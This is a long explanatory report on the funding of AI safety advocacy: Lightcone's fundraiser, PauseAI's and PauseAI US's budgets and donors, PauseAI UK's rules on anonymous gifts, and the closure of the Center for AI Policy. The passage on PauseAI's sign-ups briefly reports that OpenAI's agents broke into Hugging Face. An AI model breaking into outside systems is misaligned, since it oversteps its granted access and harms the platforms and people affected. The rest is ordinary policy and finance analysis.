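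By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) showed $1,457,155 in donations toward its $2 million goal, 4% more than Habryka's minimum for survival. The true total may be higher, since Lightcone also accepts gifts through partner charities in Europe. SFF's contribution on this sum alone would add about $182,000, which would still leave Lightcone about $360,000 short of a normal year's budget.

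| Fundraiser | Needed to continue as before | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | About $3M, including postponed interest | Just over $2M |
| Late 2025 | About $2M | At least $1.46M |

The fundraising page names some donors but does not say how many people gave. *my 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes a $100,000 gift, made mainly out of respect for Habryka's thinking and judgment; the donor later learned that SFF had matched it. Many smaller donors said they gave in return for benefits they had already received. Two AI safety researchers who gave $3,000 and $5,000 in the 2024 fundraiser said LessWrong had helped their work or careers. The $3,000 donor thought other causes might make better use of additional money once Lightcone had enough to avoid major cuts, but chose an amount that would keep LessWrong open if other users gave on the same basis.

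## How do the groups that campaign for a pause pay for their work?

Unlike Lightcone, which had to replace a funder it had relied on for years, the PauseAI groups apparently never had Open Philanthropy's money, so they built their campaigns on unpaid work, small gifts and grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). This kept their costs low but left them short of money whenever they tried to hire.

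Two separate organizations use the PauseAI name. PauseAI is an international federation of national groups with a Dutch foundation at its center. Joep Meindertsma founded it in 2023, and Maxime Fournes, a deep learning engineer, took over in December 2025. PauseAI US is an American charity with three employees, including its director, Holly Elmore. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the American group is fully independent and works with the others only informally. It raises its own money.

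### Why they organize voters

PauseAI believes that many legislators who worry about AI do nothing because no voter is asking them to act. Opposing a fast-growing industry hurts them politically, and even a convincing briefing from an expert doesn't change that. At a conference PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, MEP Saskia Bricmont told the organizers that she agreed with them but needed more public support. In Australia, a politician's aide told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that most Australians were worried about it.

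PauseAI recruits people to write to their representatives about the issue, meet them, and keep it in mind when they vote. It draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Supporters in 14 countries used one of its tools, which lets them email a politician in under a minute, to send thousands of emails about an AI summit in India. But PauseAI also argues that politicians notice these messages because the senders took time to write them, and a one-minute email is weak evidence of commitment. A meeting is better evidence but takes much more work to arrange.

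PauseAI thinks a treaty requires public demand in enough countries, agreement among experts and officials, and a workable enforcement plan. It tries to build the public demand and leaves most of the other work to groups such as MIRI. It also aims to have an organization ready for a crisis, when governments may suddenly be willing to act.

Politicians do not always need public pressure to act. PauseAI concedes that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, did not depend on an organized constituency. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety center, pointed out that the US government had banned Anthropic's Fable model without any visible public campaign. Fournes replied that one executive can quickly undo what another has done. He thought a lasting treaty that constrains a powerful industry would need much broader support than a single ban.

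PauseAI UK, the British member of the federation, has the most detailed forecast of how this support might grow. It says its protests have roughly doubled in size every seven months, and about 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026. Half of them came from Pull the Plug, a newer group concerned with AI's existing harms, so the turnout overstates PauseAI's own following. In one of PauseAI UK's two scenarios for success, a million people march in Westminster after an AI disaster. At the growth rate it claims, protests would take almost seven years to reach that size, so the scenario depends on the disaster.

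Alarming news attracted volunteers in 2026. According to *Pull the plug*, an October press report republished by Formosa Deportiva, PauseAI's weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week that an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. This supports PauseAI's prediction that crises bring in recruits, but it doesn't show that the recruits will stay or that politicians will listen to them.

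A campaign like this is hard for a funder to evaluate. The funder may have to pay for years of preparation before the crisis that would test it, and even when a campaign appears to succeed, its effect can be unclear. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians criticizing Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute early access to one model, but it did so for the next. The letter may have helped, but Google could have made the same decision without it.

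### PauseAI's income

PauseAI's funding page lists about €715,000 received by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave €422,961, or 59% of the total. The other main donors were individual supporter Greg Colbourn, the research company Conjointly, Lightspeed Grants and SFF. FLI could afford to become PauseAI's main supporter after Vitalik Buterin made a donation in 2021 that FLI's *Finances* page describes as "large and unconditional".

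PauseAI therefore depended on FLI about as heavily as MIRI had depended on Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021. FLI itself campaigns for strict limits on AI, so PauseAI probably faced less pressure to moderate its demands. But although PauseAI did not rely on the field's largest funder, it would still have been in serious trouble if FLI had stopped giving.

In June 2026, PauseAI claimed to have operated on less than $600,000 since 2023. This seems to conflict with the roughly $800,000 it received, converted at 2024 and 2025 exchange rates. Part of the explanation is that PauseAI had not spent all of this money, and in June it still had enough to last until October.

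If PauseAI had the difference of about $200,000 left in June, it was preparing to spend about $50,000 a month, twice the rate of the $300,000 a year it said it needed to survive. Either it was spending well above that minimum, or the $600,000 omitted some costs, such as those of early 2026. Any gifts it received in 2026 would make the difference larger. PauseAI said its first accounting period would end on December 31, 2025, and promised an annual report within six months. The accounts should show how much of the €715,000 it had spent by the end of 2025.

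Neither figure includes the value of unpaid work. Fournes worked full time for PauseAI for two years without a salary, mostly building the French group, and volunteers ran most of the other groups. Google also granted PauseAI $10,000 a month in free advertising. A volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded the February 2026 training conference in Brussels, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

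### Budgets and the October deadline

An older, undated plan shows how PauseAI's needs changed. When PauseAI wrote it, the group had about €90,000 in the bank and almost everyone worked for free, so the plan included a scenario with no new funding. In that scenario, PauseAI expected to keep organizing events and making small grants to volunteers. The plan also described what the group would do with €200,000, €600,000 or more than €1.2 million.

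In 2025, PauseAI advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French groups. After the change of leadership it hired executives and several country organizers. By June 2026 it needed $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team and continue operating.

| Annual budget | What PauseAI said it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The existing executive team and two training conferences a year, without expanding them |
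| About $1M | Directors of operations, policy and fundraising; two regional organizers; larger conferences; money for new groups, especially in Asia |
| About $3.5M | Five regional organizers; lobbyists in places such as the UK and EU; a content team; a chief of staff; paid advertising; about ten times as much money for national groups |

PauseAI still had a policy director on the list, so it had either not filled the job it advertised in 2025 or not kept the person it hired. It wanted a fundraising director so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing".

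These budgets are small for the field. Even the largest is about 0.35% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give in 2026, and the two smaller ones are within the range that Coefficient offers first-time governance grantees. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large and effective movement within two years. That forecast was very confident given that PauseAI had only recently started counting how many people joined its campaigns.

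Hiring also made PauseAI more fragile. A volunteer network can become less active when money runs out and recover later, but an organization with employees must keep paying them. PauseAI's rules also bar the foundation from holding more capital than it reasonably needs to continue its work. PauseAI had about four months of funding left when it made its appeal, while MIRI could pay for three years of campaigning from old gifts.

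PauseAI was still active in early October, when the press report described it as a federation in 17 countries with Fournes still in charge. It had organized protests in Paris, London and Berlin a few weeks earlier. It is unclear whether PauseAI had filled the funding gap, cut its spending or not yet run out of money. The protests are poor evidence of its finances, because an organization with so many volunteers can keep holding them after it stops paying staff.

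Grassroots groups were still "very underfunded" in November, according to *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026). Gates wanted donors to act within weeks, not months, and thought that constant shortages made groups too cautious to attempt ambitious work. The account is informed but sympathetic, because Gates founded one of these groups, Humans in Control, and most of the groups in the post wrote their own descriptions.

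### Passing the shortage to Britain

PauseAI's new structure made national groups responsible for raising their own money. The international body had paid all of PauseAI UK's costs, about £100,000 a year, but could do so only until the end of June 2026. When PauseAI UK first asked the public for donations, it had no money for July onward.

Shortly before the deadline, PauseAI UK had raised about £5,000 from individuals, enough for less than three weeks. By July, it had enough for around three months at its minimum rate of spending, according to a fundraising page on Manifund. It had therefore raised more money or cut its costs, but its funds would still last only until about the same time as the international body's.

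PauseAI France shows that a national group can support itself. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own salaried staff, and it opened ten local groups in about six months. Membership fees make a group less dependent on any one donor, although a hundred members would have to pay about £1,000 each to cover PauseAI UK's budget.

### How PauseAI US began

Elmore started as an individual organizer. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she wrote that she could leave her previous job because private donors gave her about $400 to $10,000 each, even without a tax deduction. She also received a grant from Lightcone's Lightspeed program.

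Lightspeed helped pay for both PauseAI organizations in their early years. Open Philanthropy's refusal to support Lightspeed may therefore have made it harder for several other groups to find money. No one can know whether Lightspeed would have given to the PauseAI groups again.

Foundations usually give to registered charities, so Elmore arranged for Manifund, an existing charity, to act as her fiscal sponsor, receiving donations for her new project and taking legal responsibility for them. She wrote that many common sources of charitable money still excluded PauseAI US because it was political. She was also its only fundraiser while building and running it.

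PauseAI US received nothing from SFF's main grant round in 2024, so it appealed to the public on Manifund for money for 2025. The appeal's tagline was "SFF main round did us dirty!" (listed on Manifund's *Remmelt Ellen* page). It raised $100,000, which PauseAI US said would pay for more than a third of 2025, implying a planned budget of less than $300,000. The group closed the appeal after it obtained its own charitable status and no longer needed a sponsor.

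SFF did not reject the group completely, since Elmore has also named SFF as one of the group's funders. But the decision shows that a fund whose main donor favors slowing AI may still decline to pay for a particular campaign to slow it, because the fund's evaluators compare applicants and can share a group's aims without ranking it highly.

PauseAI US's annual budget had grown to $440,000 by the time of Elmore's appeal for 2026, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. She hoped to raise $1 million so that the group could build some reserves and hire beyond its three staff. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists a grant of $200,000 on its page *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, which is enough to cover about five and a half months of that budget. With that grant, FLI became a major supporter of the American group as well as the international one.

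Small donations were less reliable. PauseAI US asked for $10,000 to buy two years of software that helps supporters call their representatives. One copy of the appeal shows that nine people had given $6,375. Gifts of this size can pay for a useful tool, but the group would need more than 600 of them to cover a year's budget.

PauseAI US can do a lot of its political work within the lobbying limits for charities. If it chooses the numerical limit, it can spend up to $88,000 of a $440,000 budget on lobbying, including at most $22,000 on urging the public to contact legislators about specific bills. Spending to promote its main demand, a treaty between the US and China to halt frontier AI development, generally doesn't count toward these limits yet. Much of the work also costs little. At a 2026 conference in Washington, one employee arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60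 volunteers.

### Elmore's charge against Open Philanthropy

An online commenter suggested that PauseAI US's financial difficulties showed a lack of enthusiasm among major funders. Elmore objected that the group had many funders and was not doing badly for its age. She also wrote that Open Philanthropy "gave me the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win.

The commenter withdrew the remark and explained that a refusal could mean anything from strong opposition to a judgment that the group narrowly missed the standard for funding.

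Elmore is a good source on whether Open Philanthropy's staff delayed or avoided answering her, but she can't directly observe their reasons. Her explanation, that the funder was protecting Anthropic, is possible because the two have ties. But Lightspeed met a similar delay, and its failure would not obviously have helped Anthropic. A shortage of grantmakers could explain both cases, so delay alone is weak evidence for her explanation.

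Elmore also thought PauseAI US was probably in a healthier position than charities that got all their money from Open Philanthropy or LTFF, because it had several funders and more control over its mission. Her point about control is reasonable, since the group has publicly accused the largest funder of favoring an AI company and so has clearly not softened its message to win a grant. But the $200,000 from FLI equals 45% of the group's annual budget, so its funding is less diversified than her description suggests.

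### What holds other donors back

Grantmakers seldom explain a refusal in public, but individual donors and allies have described several doubts about the PauseAI groups. One potential donor thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, mainly because PauseAI didn't operate in the US or China. He guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to succeed if American policymakers proposed it rather than Australian ones, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. PauseAI's supporters replied that middle powers can propose terms without seeming to surrender to either side. The donor's objection applies only to the international body, since PauseAI US works on American policy.

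The CeSIA member, who generally supported funding PauseAI, wondered why so many people who wanted to slow AI did not want to be associated with the group. An FLI statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes attributed the gap mostly to FLI's greater reach, since it had spent $17 million in 2024. He also said that respected scientists such as Yoshua Bengio kept some distance from PauseAI to preserve a middle position. If so, PauseAI's reputation limits its support to some extent, whatever its budget.

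Other critics fear that a mass movement will become hostile to technology in general, or that politicians and companies will use it for their own purposes. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. PauseAI tries to prevent drift by requiring national groups to follow a charter and a code of conduct, and it can revoke their right to use its name.

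PauseAI UK uses job losses and autonomous weapons to introduce people to more extreme risks. This can attract supporters, but it makes it harder to keep the message from drifting away from those risks. One person who attended the February march in London complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI claimed that people worried about existing harms had come to support a pause during the discussion after the march. The same attendee disputed this, saying that the organizers had agreed on that demand beforehand and that nobody had changed their mind.

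The sharpest dispute is about Elmore's behavior online. She tells people who work at AI companies, or cooperate with them, that doing so is morally wrong. One critic said she had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference with Anthropic employees and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He said even Yudkowsky had publicly objected to her treatment of an Anthropic employee. The critic would not donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, but he still told some donors that it suited their priorities.

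Elmore's staff defended the moral argument, saying that people who join AI companies mostly hear praise. Another reader found much of Elmore's writing appealing and became more interested in donating, partly because PauseAI US seemed unlikely to receive much money from Anthropic employees, so an outside gift might matter more. Elmore's approach can therefore attract some donors, but it will probably reduce the group's support from the people expected to become very rich when Anthropic lists its shares.

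A MIRI employee who attended the Washington conference in a personal capacity heard speakers endorse "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", but the lobbying training was about polite conversations with congressional staff. He agreed with PauseAI US's platform more than online arguments had led him to expect. A donor who judged the group only by its director's posts would miss most of its work, though it is reasonable to hold an organization responsible for its director's public statements.

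Because the groups share a name, the conflict also affects the international body, PauseAI. The same critic refused to donate to PauseAI while it kept the name and did not explain its early connections to PauseAI US more fully. PauseAI said it intended to give a fuller account. Until donors can easily tell the groups apart, each group's mistakes will also do some harm to the other.

### Anonymous gifts

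PauseAI UK has adopted rules for donors who want to remain publicly anonymous. Its director, Joseph Miller, would prefer to publish every donation, but says much of the money available to the group comes only on condition of anonymity. Some potential donors work at AI companies and fear retaliation. Others support political candidates whom the industry might spend against, or want to fund policy groups that avoid association with protesters.

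The last reason shows that the stigma can affect donors as well as grantees. Someone may think a pause campaign deserves money but fear that giving publicly would make their other projects less effective. They can contribute anonymously, but this makes support for a pause look rarer than it is.

Secret funding is risky for a movement that claims to represent ordinary citizens. A donor might want PauseAI UK to attack one AI company and spare a rival, or hope to profit from a fall in share prices. A foreign government might want to restrict British companies. Hiding donors' identities from the group itself would not solve this, because outsiders couldn't verify that the group didn't know who they were. PauseAI UK therefore requires large donors to identify themselves privately.

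| Size of gift | What PauseAI UK requires |
|---|---|
| Above £1,000 | Name, email address and country of residence, followed by a check for sanctions, political office or public notoriety |
| Above £10,000 | Also nationality, the name on the paying account, the source of the money, any third party or foreign power behind the gift, whether the donor will remain solvent, and major financial interests in AI |

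Donors don't have to declare diversified investments such as index funds. A large stake in one AI company doesn't automatically disqualify a donor, but the gift must then be unrestricted, and the group will return it if the donor tries to influence strategy. Similar rules apply to advisers who recommend gifts, since an adviser with many wealthy clients can have as much influence as a donor. The group won't reveal who has declined to give, because people could then identify the donors by elimination.

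The board decides whether to accept each gift. Its members are Miller, Meindertsma, the author David Wood and the alignment researcher Jonathan Bostock, all longtime PauseAI members. Only Miller has ever received pay from PauseAI, so the other three have no salary at stake. But they all want the campaign to continue, which could make it hard to refuse a large gift when money is short. An independent reviewer who could see the donors' names would be a stronger safeguard.

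Other campaigns disclose less. Pull the Plug's organizers told the press that their funder works in the AI industry and wants to stay anonymous. Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched in August 2026 and wants to pause AI and place it under public control, was offering organizers $2,000 a week but named no donors, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. Protos is hostile to the campaign and quoted a skeptic who called it astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. Paying organizers doesn't show that the supporters are insincere, but outsiders can't tell whether a campaign depends on a single donor if its donors are secret.

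## How were groups lobbying for strict AI laws funded, and which of them closed?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, stopped most of its work in June 2025 because it had run out of money. It needed at least $1.6 million a year because it hired experienced lobbyists, whereas PauseAI relied on volunteers. CAIP had almost no reserves when its funding fell by more than half. Other groups lobbying for AI safety laws received large grants that year.

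### What CAIP wanted from Congress

Four volunteers with no political experience launched CAIP in June 2023. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, lists Lightspeed and private donors as the group's initial funders. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had worked on product safety cases, joined as legislative director and later became executive director.

CAIP's main product was a draft law, the Responsible AI Act. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to private auditors. A small new government office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill also had rules on liability, including a right for groups of people to sue after an AI disaster that caused at least $1 billion in damage. It would require large data centers to know who their customers were and wholesalers to report large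 sales of AI chips, and it would give the government emergency powers over AI systems that were escaping human control.

Green-Lowe focused on Congress because he thought only Congress could both overrule the largest AI companies and make lasting rules. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to President Biden's order on AI, and the federal government can override state laws.

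CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe thought an enforced global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, but he found that mentioning one to congressional staff led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting," while proposing audits got CAIP invited back. He also argued that his bill would make a later pause possible, because the government didn't know who owned advanced chips and had too few experts to enforce a ban.

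CAIP sought weaker restrictions than MIRI or PauseAI. Its bill resembled the licensing that Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser had personally proposed, so the bill's strictness alone does not explain well why Open Philanthropy chose not to fund CAIP.

### What CAIP achieved

By May 2025, CAIP had held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices, and news outlets had quoted or featured it 46 times. Green-Lowe said his team met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. The 406 meetings average about 53 a quarter, so CAIP could have met only a small share of the 535 congressional offices that often.

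Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. According to Green-Lowe, the edits strengthened a proposed safety office or protected its officials' financial independence. He wouldn't name the congressional offices, citing Washington's norms of confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. Congress was unusually unproductive, and none of the three bills passed.

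CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour there.

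A former employee's account of the closure, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* ("AIS" means AI safety), says of CAIP's impact that "we don't really know." CAIP was building relationships that it hoped to use after a crisis, but it closed before it could test them. It could get meetings and occasionally change a draft, which is respectable for a group that averaged about six full-time staff, but its record doesn't show that it made a strict law more likely.

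### How the money ran out

Fundraising was easy at first. Green-Lowe said that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. He spent about 80 hours finding someone to hire and about one hour raising a year's pay for that person. The Center for AI Policy wrote in *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025* that its main supporters were "mid-level and major donors" and that it had recently received money from SFF.

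According to the same appeal, CAIP had enough money to last through the first quarter of 2025, but it still grew to its full size of ten employees in January. Green-Lowe denied that this was a planning failure, arguing that the team had looked modest given the money available in 2024. That defense is only partly convincing because, although CAIP had no reason to expect donations to fall so suddenly, an organization that expands with about three months of secured income can't survive even an ordinary funding delay.

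In 2025 CAIP asked eight funders for money without success: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. None offered specific criticisms. Some said other opportunities looked better or that they no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding.

The eight judgments were not independent. If several funders asked the same people about CAIP, one person's poor opinion could have lost it several grants. A representative of Manifund also wrote that Manifund hadn't spoken to CAIP before and was happy to handle donations for it, so it is unclear what form Manifund's refusal took.

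When Green-Lowe appealed to the public in May, CAIP had about $150,000 and was spending $133,000 a month. It had five possible sources of money left, but most would pay too late. FLI would announce its decision in June, and SFF probably wouldn't pay until September or October. A private donor had promised money for a companion charity that the tax authorities had not yet approved. Even if all five had paid generously, CAIP would barely have covered its costs for the year.

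Green-Lowe saw no useful way to shrink CAIP. Its two lobbyists already covered all of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed experts and organizers to answer congressional offices' questions. Lower salaries had attracted weak candidates. Yet CAIP had operated with five or fewer employees for most of its first year, so it probably could have stayed open as a smaller lobbying group if it had started cutting before it had nearly run out of money.

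The appeal raised some money from individuals, including $10,000 from a supporter who thought about it overnight. Another supporter was unwilling to give alone, because relationships in Washington take years to produce results and a donation would achieve much less if CAIP closed anyway. This person would have pledged money on the condition that enough others contributed. CAIP's Manifund appeal had a similar condition, but its minimum was $50,000, enough to run CAIP for about 11 days.

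According to a notice on its website, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had laid off most of its staff but kept a small reserve to review important bills and support its grassroots network. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund CAIP contributed to the closure, as did the refusals of other funders, but CAIP does not appear to have had an Open Philanthropy grant before then.

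### Did funders pay for too much research?

Green-Lowe published his appeal as the first of seven posts in a 2025 series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He argued that the field's funders had paid for many policy ideas but too few people to persuade politicians to adopt them. He described 11 "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had turned into a detailed bill or taken to Congress.

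Part of his reasoning was that AI governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it. When there are few advocates, additional researchers add almost nothing. He also thought most papers helped advocates only indirectly. A theoretical paper might help someone improve a proposal, which someone else would have to draft as a bill before an advocate could present it to a politician.

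Green-Lowe argued that the field should have more advocates than researchers, and he counted staff on organizations' websites and LinkedIn pages to support this. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He excluded technical safety researchers and government employees. He classified many people based on a quick judgment of their biographies and did not publish the list, though he offered to show it privately to critics he trusted.

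The table shows how the ratio changes under different assumptions. The fourth row uses an adjustment that Green-Lowe made himself, and the last row uses a more generous version of it.

| Assumption | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's ten employees, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British organizations | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
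| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half an advocate's effectiveness | 182 | 66 | 2.8 |
| Researchers spend 30% of their time on advocacy, at full effectiveness | 142 | 117 | 1.2 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers spend their time, since many work at think tanks that also brief officials. The count would also miss a lobbyist at an outside firm whose biography didn't mention AI governance. The former employee thought five to one was more realistic. The 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeated the figure of about 3.6 without a new count, so it does not show whether the balance had changed.

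Even an accurate ratio would not prove that funders had made a mistake. Green-Lowe assumed that research has an effect mainly through advocates employed by the AI safety movement, but government staff and AI companies can use a good paper without them. His argument is strongest for abstract papers that no official has asked for, and weaker for research on how regulators can test a model.

The former employee also estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy, counting only direct lobbying, mostly by 501(c)(4) organizations. The estimate is very uncertain, and the former employee was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5%. A 2.5% share of the $566 million in Manifund's tally for 2025 would be about $14 million, and the 1% to 15% range would be roughly $6 million to $85 million.

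The estimate leaves out much of the campaigning by charities such as MIRI, which spent $3.8 million on outreach in 2025. In the comments on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, the post's author agreed with a reader that a group's type of work matters more than its legal form.

The AI industry almost certainly spends far more on lobbying than the safety groups do. Green-Lowe had cited the number of corporate lobbyists, but when a reader questioned this, he conceded that it was a poor measure of influence and that he didn't have figures for the industry's total spending. He did have a figure for Meta, which spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, 15 times what CAIP needed for a year.

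### The grantmakers' backgrounds

Green-Lowe attributed the imbalance to researchers choosing the grants. He examined the public biographies of grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF, and found one person with clear experience as a political advocate. He counted that person as one expert, five borderline cases as 0.5 each and ten people with minor political experience as 0.15 each, for a total of five. He counted 19 researchers by similar rules.

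The fractions are arbitrary, but the imbalance does not depend on them, since he found 15 people with mainly research backgrounds and only one clear advocate. The census is a less reliable guide to who decides on grants, because it left out SFF's anonymous evaluators and because most of the funders sometimes consult outside political experts. Green-Lowe replied that many of these advisers were quite junior, and that a grantmaker could ignore them without having to explain why.

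Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision not to fund CAIP, and Longview advertised for an AI policy expert in June. Both apparently wanted more policy expertise. But an experienced political adviser might also have rejected CAIP, perhaps with more confidence. SFF, which Green-Lowe considered better than average in political expertise, had supported CAIP. This fits his theory, but Tallinn's enthusiasm for regulating AI explains it just as well.

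Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft of this criticism a week before he published it. Several corrected factual errors, but none gave an explanation that satisfied him. One grantmaker warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted.

### The case against CAIP

People familiar with the funding decisions told the former employee that CAIP's own problems had mattered more than any general opposition to advocacy. The former employee had first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but changed their mind after these conversations. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. This account is unusually good evidence because the former employee admired CAIP and had little reason to invent it.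 Nobody they spoke to thought that CAIP had done more harm than good.

A commenter on the May appeal, who knew little about CAIP, pointed out that funders often know things about an applicant that they won't publish, so a donor who steps in after every large funder has refused may be supporting a group with serious hidden faults. The commenter also noticed that no funder had publicly vouched for CAIP, as Eli Rose had for Lightcone. Donors' caution is reasonable here, but it makes the first few refusals very damaging, because later donors treat them as evidence against the group.

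Some funders worried that one group's lobbying would use up the time legislators had for another's. The former employee expected the opposite, and noted that Foster attended more AI safety events after the demonstration. But by Green-Lowe's own estimate, an average staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, and a single bad meeting could take up all of it. CAIP's best contacts must have had far more time than that, since some met with it every quarter, so the concern is more serious for a first meeting than for later ones.

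The risk of partisan backlash is harder to dismiss. A failed research project mostly wastes money, but clumsy lobbying could persuade one party that AI safety is the other's cause, or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. CAIP tried to avoid this by hiring former aides to both a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress. In April 2025 it also rewrote its bill to rely less on bureaucracy and more on private auditors. The former employee agreed that funders should hold lobbying to a higher standard than research, but thought they had set the standard too high, because AI was becoming a political issue whether or not safety groups took part.

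Tax law also limited who could fund CAIP, because it was a 501(c)(4), which many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily support. About 40% of its work could have qualified for charitable money, so it was setting up a companion charity.

### ControlAI's more radical request

ControlAI, which briefs legislators in Britain and elsewhere, wants governments to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, the kind of request that CAIP thought would end a meeting. Gabriel Alfour devised its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, to address the risk of human extinction. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence, the danger it poses or what it would take to stop it. In his view, most AI policy groups act as though they must first overcome resistance, and therefore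 worry too much about looking respectable.

CAIP's experience supports the first half of this diagnosis, because people in some congressional offices needed information more than persuasion. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met people from at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a congressman's district office asked him for material explaining what a data center was.

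The blank stares at the mention of a ban are evidence against the second half, but fairly weak evidence, because CAIP had not studied attitudes to a moratorium and Green-Lowe told a reader that PauseAI would know more. He guessed that a unilateral American moratorium would need months of protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War. A smaller movement might be enough if Britain, the EU and China had credibly agreed to join. If he was right, a lobby that won support for a ban abroad would also make a ban easier to win in Washington.

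*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post by the head of a think tank that does this sort of work, reports that 40 members of Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by 2026. According to the post, the number had grown from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, five members would have become 40 in less than a year and a half, so growth must have been much slower for part of the period. Speeches about the danger are also far from votes for a ban, and the count doesn't link them to a particular lobby.

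The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list ControlAI. The announcement covers most but not all of one year's recommendations, so Tallinn or another donor may support the group. Comparing ControlAI with CAIP therefore gives better evidence about how to approach legislators than about how to fund a lobby.

### Lobbies that won grants

CAIP's American peers make a better financial comparison. The amounts in this table come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The other details come from the former employee's survey of the field, written a few months after CAIP stopped operating.

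| Group | Main work | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI policy of all kinds in Washington, including present harms | A significant Good Ventures grant, recommended by Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | National security, especially control over AI chips | $772,000 from SFF in 2025 |
| Encode | State and federal bills, with some grassroots work | A fairly large FLI grant, and $516,000 from SFF in 2025 |
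| Secure AI Project | Safety laws in state legislatures | $520,000 from SFF in 2025 |

SFF's evaluators recommended only $383,000 for Secure AI Project, but SFF had already advanced it more than that. The three SFF grants total about $1.8 million, slightly more than CAIP's minimum annual budget. CAIP isn't on the list, but it had stopped work months before it expected SFF to pay, so its absence doesn't show that SFF had turned against it.

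The grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows that the largest funder was willing to pay for a lobby. It was the only grant of this kind that the former employee found in Open Philanthropy's public records. Green-Lowe associated the group with moderate bills, such as more money for the government's work on voluntary AI standards. He thought such bills would probably pass without CAIP's help once Congress returned to the subject. Open Philanthropy may have preferred these aims or thought the group was better run. Both were probably true. The group had built the largest team in the field and hired people with long experience of making policy.

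Secure AI Project's record is evidence against the idea that CAIP failed because it wanted binding rules. The group co-sponsored California's SB 53, an AI safety bill, and worked closely with the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Secure AI Project asked for less than CAIP's licensing regime, and it worked in state legislatures, which were more likely to act than Congress. Donors could therefore see results within a year or two, while CAIP was asking them to fund influence in Congress that might not produce results until after a disaster.

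Groups with strict demands could still raise money. FLI supported PauseAI US, which wanted a treaty to halt frontier development. But CAIP would have spent PauseAI US's entire annual budget in a little over three months. CAIP had chosen an expensive way to pursue a distant goal and had no large donor committed to it, so it needed many people to renew their gifts while its reputation was getting worse.

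## Did small donors or other wealthy donors replace the largest funder?

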